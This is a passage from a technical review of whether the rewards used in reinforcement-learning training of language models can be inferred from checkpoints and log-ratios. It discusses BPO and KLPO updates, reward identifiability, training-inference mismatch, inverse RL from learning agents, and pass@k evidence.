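The version of BPO that developers would actually run is further from mirror descent. It divides advantages by their standard deviation and drops the log-ratio term that would stop the update at its target. It also replaces each KL divergence with a version that distinguishes only the sampled token from all others. The resulting gradient weight is approximately

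( 1 − π_t(a | s) ) / ( 1 − π(a | s) )

and BPO applies GRPO's clipping rule to this weight instead of the probability ratio. A token that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a ratio of 2 but a weight of only 1.01. One that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 has a ratio of 1.06 and a weight of 2. The clip therefore mainly restrains tokens the model is already confident about, whereas PPO's clip mainly restrains rare ones.

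On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, BPO reached a peak average of 50.5% on the AIME competitions from 2024 to 2026. That was 11.0 percentage points above GRPO with clip-higher and 3.1 above CISPO, the strongest of the four alternatives. These scores are weak evidence of whether the updates reached the token-level target. Without the stopping term, the log-ratios depend on the number of gradient steps.

Zhang's method, KLPO, keeps that term, so the updates weaken as the policy approaches the target. It needs only one response per prompt and no separate network to predict values. That makes it the better candidate for inversion in principle, but Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work. Zhang also describes approximations to the KL divergence that take less compute, but some of them would move the optimum away from the target.

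### Why step rewards are harder to recover than totals

A developer might also reward individual steps, such as a sound line of working. Suppose the developer in the example gives 0.3 points for starting with "Guess" and takes 0.3 points away at the next token, whatever it is. The total reward is still 1 for B and 0 for C and D. An exact optimiser would produce the same policy as before, so we could not detect these step rewards from the probabilities.

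This is a case of potential-based shaping, in which the developer chooses any function Φ of the state and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such additions preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, may alter it unless we know more about the environment.

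Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the ambiguity for policies that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. For any observed policy and any choice of state values v, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with those values. With a KL penalty and no discounting, the reward for adding token a to text s is

r(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + v(s) − v(s′)

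Each unfinished response has one free number, v. If we set v to zero for finished responses and add up the steps, every value cancels except v(x), so the total reward has only one unknown constant per prompt.

Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which the ambiguity disappears, but ordinary text generation fails several of them:

- With a fixed time limit and a reward that doesn't depend on time, the agent must be able to return to its starting state. A text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier prefix.
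- If the reward depends only on the state, the states must be linked through shared predecessors. Every prefix has just one predecessor, so we can add a constant to the reward for a prefix and subtract it from all its extensions without changing any total.
- Two policies trained on the same reward can identify it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way.

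The last condition could work for text. If a response can end after any token, comparing two runs with different, known discount factors determines every step reward except for a constant shared by all the first tokens. This requires the same β and exact training in both runs. A developer would have little reason to train a model twice like this, and an outsider would rarely have both policies.

If we know that the developer rewarded only finished responses, that also removes the ambiguity, up to one constant per prompt. This is a reasonable assumption for a model trained only on final answers.

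### Tools with random outputs

An agent that searches the web or runs programs doesn't fully control what happens next. Zhang gives a minimal counterexample in which the agent has only one possible action and then receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. With β = 1, an exponential tilt of the whole episode would raise the chance of success from 50% to 73%. No policy can do this, because the agent cannot influence the outcome. Its log-ratio is zero whether the reward is 0 or 1.

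Suppose instead that an agent chooses between two search engines. One finds the necessary document 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and the agent answers correctly whenever it has the document. After one exact token-level step with β = 1, the log-ratios of the two choices differ by 0.4. Two successful runs that used different engines therefore differ by 0.4, although both earned one point. A success and a failure with the same engine have the same log-ratio if the agent has no further choices to make. The observer learns the average reward that follows each choice but cannot tell which runs succeeded.

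If the agent does make further choices, the observer can compare different continuations after the same tool output. Runs that received different outputs are not directly comparable, because each output acts like a new prompt and leads to a state with its own unknown value.

Random outputs need not harm training. Zhang shows that they add noise to KLPO's gradient but do not bias it.

### When nobody recorded the previous policy

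These formulas all need the probabilities of the policy that generated the training responses. In large systems, that policy is often neither the latest checkpoint nor an exact match for any checkpoint.

Long agent episodes finish at unpredictable times, so Zhang treats stale samplers as permanent in agent training. Suppose every update makes an exact response-level step from a policy that is four updates older than the current one. The tenth policy is then a tilt of the fifth, which is a tilt of the base model. Ten updates with η = 0.5 would produce a log-ratio gap of 1 between correct and wrong responses, instead of 5. If a batch mixes responses from several old policies, each defines a different target. The result is a compromise that depends on how many responses came from each, even if the network can represent any policy. An observer would need to know which policy version produced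 each response to work out the update's target.

Version numbers don't capture the mismatch between the generating software and the training software. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two using the same Qwen3-8B weights. In one sentence, the most likely next word in the generating software was "that", while in the training software it was a colon and a line break. Differences were small on average, but in training runs with a smaller model, the largest log-probability difference in a batch could reach about 1. Batch size can also change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and therefore the result.

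The same paper introduces a generation engine that matches the training software bit for bit. With an ordinary engine, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. Both runs used the same reward function, so the difference between the two final policies came from numerical details.

A smaller test is more relevant to inversion. Over the first ten steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage with the ordinary engine, and none did with the matching one. But not all such reversals should be attributed to the software. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* attributes them to interactions between tokens in the same batch, which a matching engine would not remove.

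Corrections for the mismatch leave their own mark on the log-ratios. The usual method multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, and caps large ratios. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ratio equals

p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where p is the training probability and ε is the difference in log-odds between the two programs. If ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.55 for one with p = 0.10. A cap of 2 leaves the confident token alone but cuts the uncertain token's gradient by about a fifth. Large differences are much more common in mixture-of-experts models, where the two programs sometimes activate different experts. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that tightens as p rises, which spreads the bias more evenly across tokens but doesn't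 remove it.

These corrections require the generating software to record the probability of each sampled token. If developers kept those records and released them with the checkpoints, an observer could recalculate the weights the trainer applied. The records would still not be enough for the exact token-level inverse, which requires the generating software's probabilities for every possible next token.

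## Attempts to recover rewards from checkpoints and log-ratios

Several groups have recovered a reward by observing a policy as it learns, but in grid worlds and simulated robots rather than language models. In language models, log-ratios have separated right answers from wrong ones well when developers trained the model for that purpose. In a small test on a model without that training, the log-ratio varied mainly with the length of the response.

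### Watching an agent improve

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour and usually assumes a near-optimal expert. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) instead studied an agent that is still improving. Its early mistakes are useful because they show what it learned to avoid.

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements. It values reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. Let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect, under its current policy π₁, after taking action a in state s. The next policy is then

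π₂(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

so α log π₂ equals Q plus a constant for each state. Potential-based shaping, the ambiguity from the previous section, changes Q by exactly such a constant. This means that α log π₂ is the correct Q for some shaped version of the reward. Subtracting the expected value of the next state from it gives

r̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ · E[ KL( π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′) ) ]

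where γ is the discount factor and the average is over the next state s′. The reward r̄ has the same optimal policy as the true one. To compute it, the observer needs two consecutive policies, α, γ and the probabilities of moving between states.

In a grid world with exactly known policies, the learner scored −19.7 before one update and 0.72 after it. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible result. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled actions per update and the wrong α (0.7 instead of 0.3). They also tried learners that broke the assumption about the update rule:

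| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Score with recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The simulated robots learned with PPO. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, agents trained on the recovered reward scored 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they scored −0.99, much worse than the first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell so often early in training that the observer inferred that falling was rewarded.

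These scores measure whether a recovered reward is useful, not whether it is accurate, because two quite different rewards can train equally good robots. The method also starts from a reward fitted to imitate the learner's last observed behaviour, and the new agent starts as a copy of that behaviour, so imitation alone could explain a score near 1, but not a score of 1.5.

### Learners that follow a gradient

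Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make an assumption closer to current language-model recipes. Each update adds the gradient of the expected reward, multiplied by a learning rate α_t, to the policy's parameters θ. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The change in the parameters is then

θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t · G_t · ω

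where ω contains the unknown weights and each column of G_t is the gradient of one feature's expected total. An observer who knows everything except ω can find it by least squares. One update is enough if no column of G_t is a combination of the others.

In the four-response example, the first step of plain policy gradient changed the logits of A and B by 0.158α and 0.0079α. Dividing by their base probabilities, 0.20 and 0.01, gives 0.79α for both, so an observer who knows the update rule can tell that A and B earned the same reward.

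For a reasoning model, the features might be correctness, length and the share of words in the target language. The observer would then estimate only three weights from billions of parameter changes. They could estimate G_t by sampling responses from the earlier checkpoint. If the model was trained with Adam, they would also need the optimiser's state.

Estimating G_t from samples introduces error. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on this error with two parts, one that shrinks as the observer sees more updates and one that shrinks only with more samples from each policy. In their grid world, a single update was enough to recover the reward weights when the gradient estimate was accurate. With only five short episodes per policy, the estimated weights approached the true ones as the observer saw more updates. They normalised both sets of weights before comparing them, so the experiment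 tests the proportions of the reward and not its scale.

If the observer sees only actions, the method first fits a policy to the behaviour at each stage, then alternately estimates the learning rates and the reward weights.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network, so they don't need known features. They assume REINFORCE updates with a known, small learning rate, and they observe only states and actions. Because each policy produces little data, they group 15 consecutive episodes and treat them as if one policy had generated them all. Larger groups provide more data but mix policies that differ more.

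The learner crossed a 7-by-7 grid over 5,000 episodes. A new policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The result depended on the size of the network used to copy the learner's policy. The learner's own network had 16 hidden units. A copy with 24 worked equally well, but with 32 the score fell to 46.9. Reward estimates also varied most for squares the learner rarely visited, much as a language model's reward is hardest to recover for responses it rarely gives.

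### When the observer assumes the wrong rule

Ramponi and colleagues compared their method with that of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner in a grid world. The Ramponi method recovered the reward weights in every case, even when the learner did not follow a gradient. The Jacq method, which is older, failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others.

The older method failed again on Hopper, where the newer one found a useful reward. But the newer method only had to estimate two weights there, one for distance moved and one for effort, while the older one had to fit a neural network. Those two features may have helped the newer method as much as its assumed update rule did.

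The soft-improvement formula would give badly wrong rewards if applied to a language model. After one exact KL step with β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C in the example are 0.400, 0.020 and 0.514. If each response is a single action and α = 1, the formula equates the reward with the log-probability under the new policy, up to a constant. The observer would conclude that A earned 3 points more than B, although the two earned the same reward, and that the wrong answer C earned 0.25 points more than A. The formula doesn't include the base model, so the observer would mistake the base model's preferences for differences in reward.

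An observer needs a third checkpoint to detect such a mistake. Suppose the developer used plain policy gradient and the observer assumes exact tilts. B's apparent margin over C is 51% of A's in the first small step, but 44% over the whole run, which ends at a success rate of 0.975. Under the correct rule, the two figures would match if the reward stayed the same. However, a real change in the reward, such as a new length penalty, could also make them differ.

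The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. Jacq and colleagues used every fifth PPO update and treated the five as one improvement, which worked for Ant but failed for Hopper. With exact KL steps and a constant reward, skipping checkpoints changes only the scale of the recovered reward. With gradient steps, G_t changes between checkpoints, so a single equation for a gap of several hundred steps would be a poor approximation. The one-step inverse for Kimi-style updates has the same weakness.

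*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about the reward without knowing the learner's update rule. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It first assumes only that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is the one the learner chose last. But no method can guarantee to recover the rest of the reward, because a learner that always takes the same action might be rewarded only for that action or equally for every action.

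The same limit applies to PPO if all we know is mirror learning's guarantee that the policy converges to the maximum reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner whose action probabilities approach exp(βR), up to normalisation, with β known. The observer can estimate the whole reward, up to a constant, from the logarithms of the action frequencies. If the learner's total error grows like √T over T steps, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks to zero. But the bound on the observer's error is inversely proportional to the smallest action probability, which makes it useless for individual chains of reasoning. Like soft improvement, this model leaves out the base policy.

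### Log-ratios that developers trained to be readable

LaSeR, the method of Yang and colleagues, makes a language model's log-ratio carry the reward on purpose. After the model finishes a response, LaSeR looks at the probability of one unused special token coming next. The score is

β_v · ( log π(token | x, y) − c )

where c is the token's average log-probability under the reference model, about −23 for Qwen2.5-7B. An extra squared loss trains this score to equal 1 after a correct response and 0 after a wrong one. With β_v = 0.1, a score of 1 requires the token's probability to rise from e⁻²³ to e⁻¹³, which is still far too small to affect what the model writes.

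This design also avoids the unknown constant for each prompt. The token starts out so improbable that the normaliser stays almost exactly 1, so its logarithm is close to zero. Scores are therefore comparable between problems, unlike ordinary log-ratios.

Yang and colleagues counted a response as correct if its score exceeded 0.5. They compared this with asking GRPO-trained models in words whether their own answers were right. The F1 figures below are the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong ones, averaged over mathematics benchmarks:

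| Starting model | GRPO, asked in words | LaSeR score |
|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 |

A separate 72-billion-parameter reward model achieved 80.0 when judging answers from the LaSeR-trained Qwen model, barely more than the 7-billion-parameter model did when judging its own. On general reasoning questions, the scores overlapped more, and F1 stayed between 65% and 70% during training.

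The comparison doesn't test inversion, because it used the GRPO models' answers to a question, not their log-ratios. LaSeR's score works because the loss trained it to encode the reward. An outsider could read the score from a released model only if they knew which token to check. The score would reveal only the verdict on correctness, not any other rewards the developer might have used.

Implicit process rewards apply the log-ratio formula to each token and use the result as a score for that step of the reasoning. Here too, the model is trained so that its log-ratios predict correctness. According to Yang and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that fitting a policy's log-ratios directly to the reward, without the log-partition function, makes the policy worse at generating answers. The four-response example shows why, because a perfect fit with β = 1 would need log-ratios of 1 for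 correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, and the probabilities would then add up to 1.36.

### A log-ratio without special training

Direct tests on models without such training appear to be rare. In a small one, Yang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to one AIME 2024 problem from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base by reinforcement learning, and computed the log-ratios to that base model. In every response, the running total of the log-ratios tended to rise with the number of tokens, and longer responses generally ended with higher totals. They therefore decided against ranking answers by their log-ratios.

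The upward trend arises because, at each position, the average log-ratio of a token sampled from the trained model is the KL divergence from that model to the base model, which is never negative. If it averages 0.01 per token, the total over an 8,000-token response is 80. A faithful tilt with rewards of 1 and 0 could give a correct answer a log-ratio that large only if the base model almost never succeeded. At a base success rate of 0.01, the log-ratio would be at most log(100), or about 4.6.

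A result from a single problem is weak evidence for a general conclusion. But the test is easy to repeat on any model released with its base model, and comparing correct and wrong responses of similar length would make it more informative.

### Does the trained model stay within the base model's repertoire?

A tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't produce a response that had zero probability before. This rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every response some probability. But if correctness is the only reward, an exact tilt should raise the success rate on every training problem that the base model solves some of the time. It should also raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for every k.

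In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

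Pass@k can fall while the average success rate rises. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.001%. The average success rate rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. An exact tilt could not have reduced the success rate on the second problem.

The benchmark results could reflect poor generalisation to new problems, which the theory of exact steps doesn't cover. But Yue and colleagues also followed a training run in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. This decline is harder to reconcile with a tilt, and it fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that policy gradient can make rare good responses even rarer while the average reward improves. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made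 pass@128 much lower.

The sampling settings weaken this evidence somewhat. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens that make up the last 5% of probability at each position. A response can therefore become impossible to sample even though the policy still gives it a positive probability. Raising the trained model's temperature until it had the same entropy as the base model slightly improved its pass@k, but the base model remained ahead.

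Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) scores the reasoning separately from the answer and takes a more favourable view of training, arguing that rewarding answers alone also encourages correct reasoning.

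Yue and colleagues also measured the trained model's responses by their perplexity under the base model, which is lower for more predictable text. On two AIME problems, it was about as low as for the base model's most typical responses. But perplexity averages over tokens. Over 5,000 tokens, a change in perplexity from 1.21 to 1.20 alters the total log-probability by more than 40. A response can therefore have a typical perplexity under the base model and still have a very large log-ratio.

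Pass@k is of little use for identifying which update rule a developer used. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was always between 42.6 and 43.9 points. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's, so pass@k can detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve.

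Later work disagrees about whether the narrowing is permanent. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) suggests that trained models fall behind at large k because they overfit the training reward. Yao and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right, because the model's range shrinks early in training but may expand later as rare but better tokens start to gain probability. As evidence of expansion, they cite the ProRL project, which used reference resets and reported that long training reached new regions of the solution space. They also cite Fang Wu and colleagues, who occasionally found correct solutions beyond the base model's practical reach.

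Even those discoveries would be compatible with a tilt. Yao and colleagues point out that an answer counts as new under pass@k roughly when its probability rises above 1/k. If a solution's probability grows from one in a million to one in a hundred, it will look new in 256 attempts, but a log-ratio of 9.2 accounts for the increase. A better test of the tilt would measure the success rate on each training problem before and after the run, sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1. If correctness was the only reward, a clear fall in the success rate on any problem would rule out an exact tilt.
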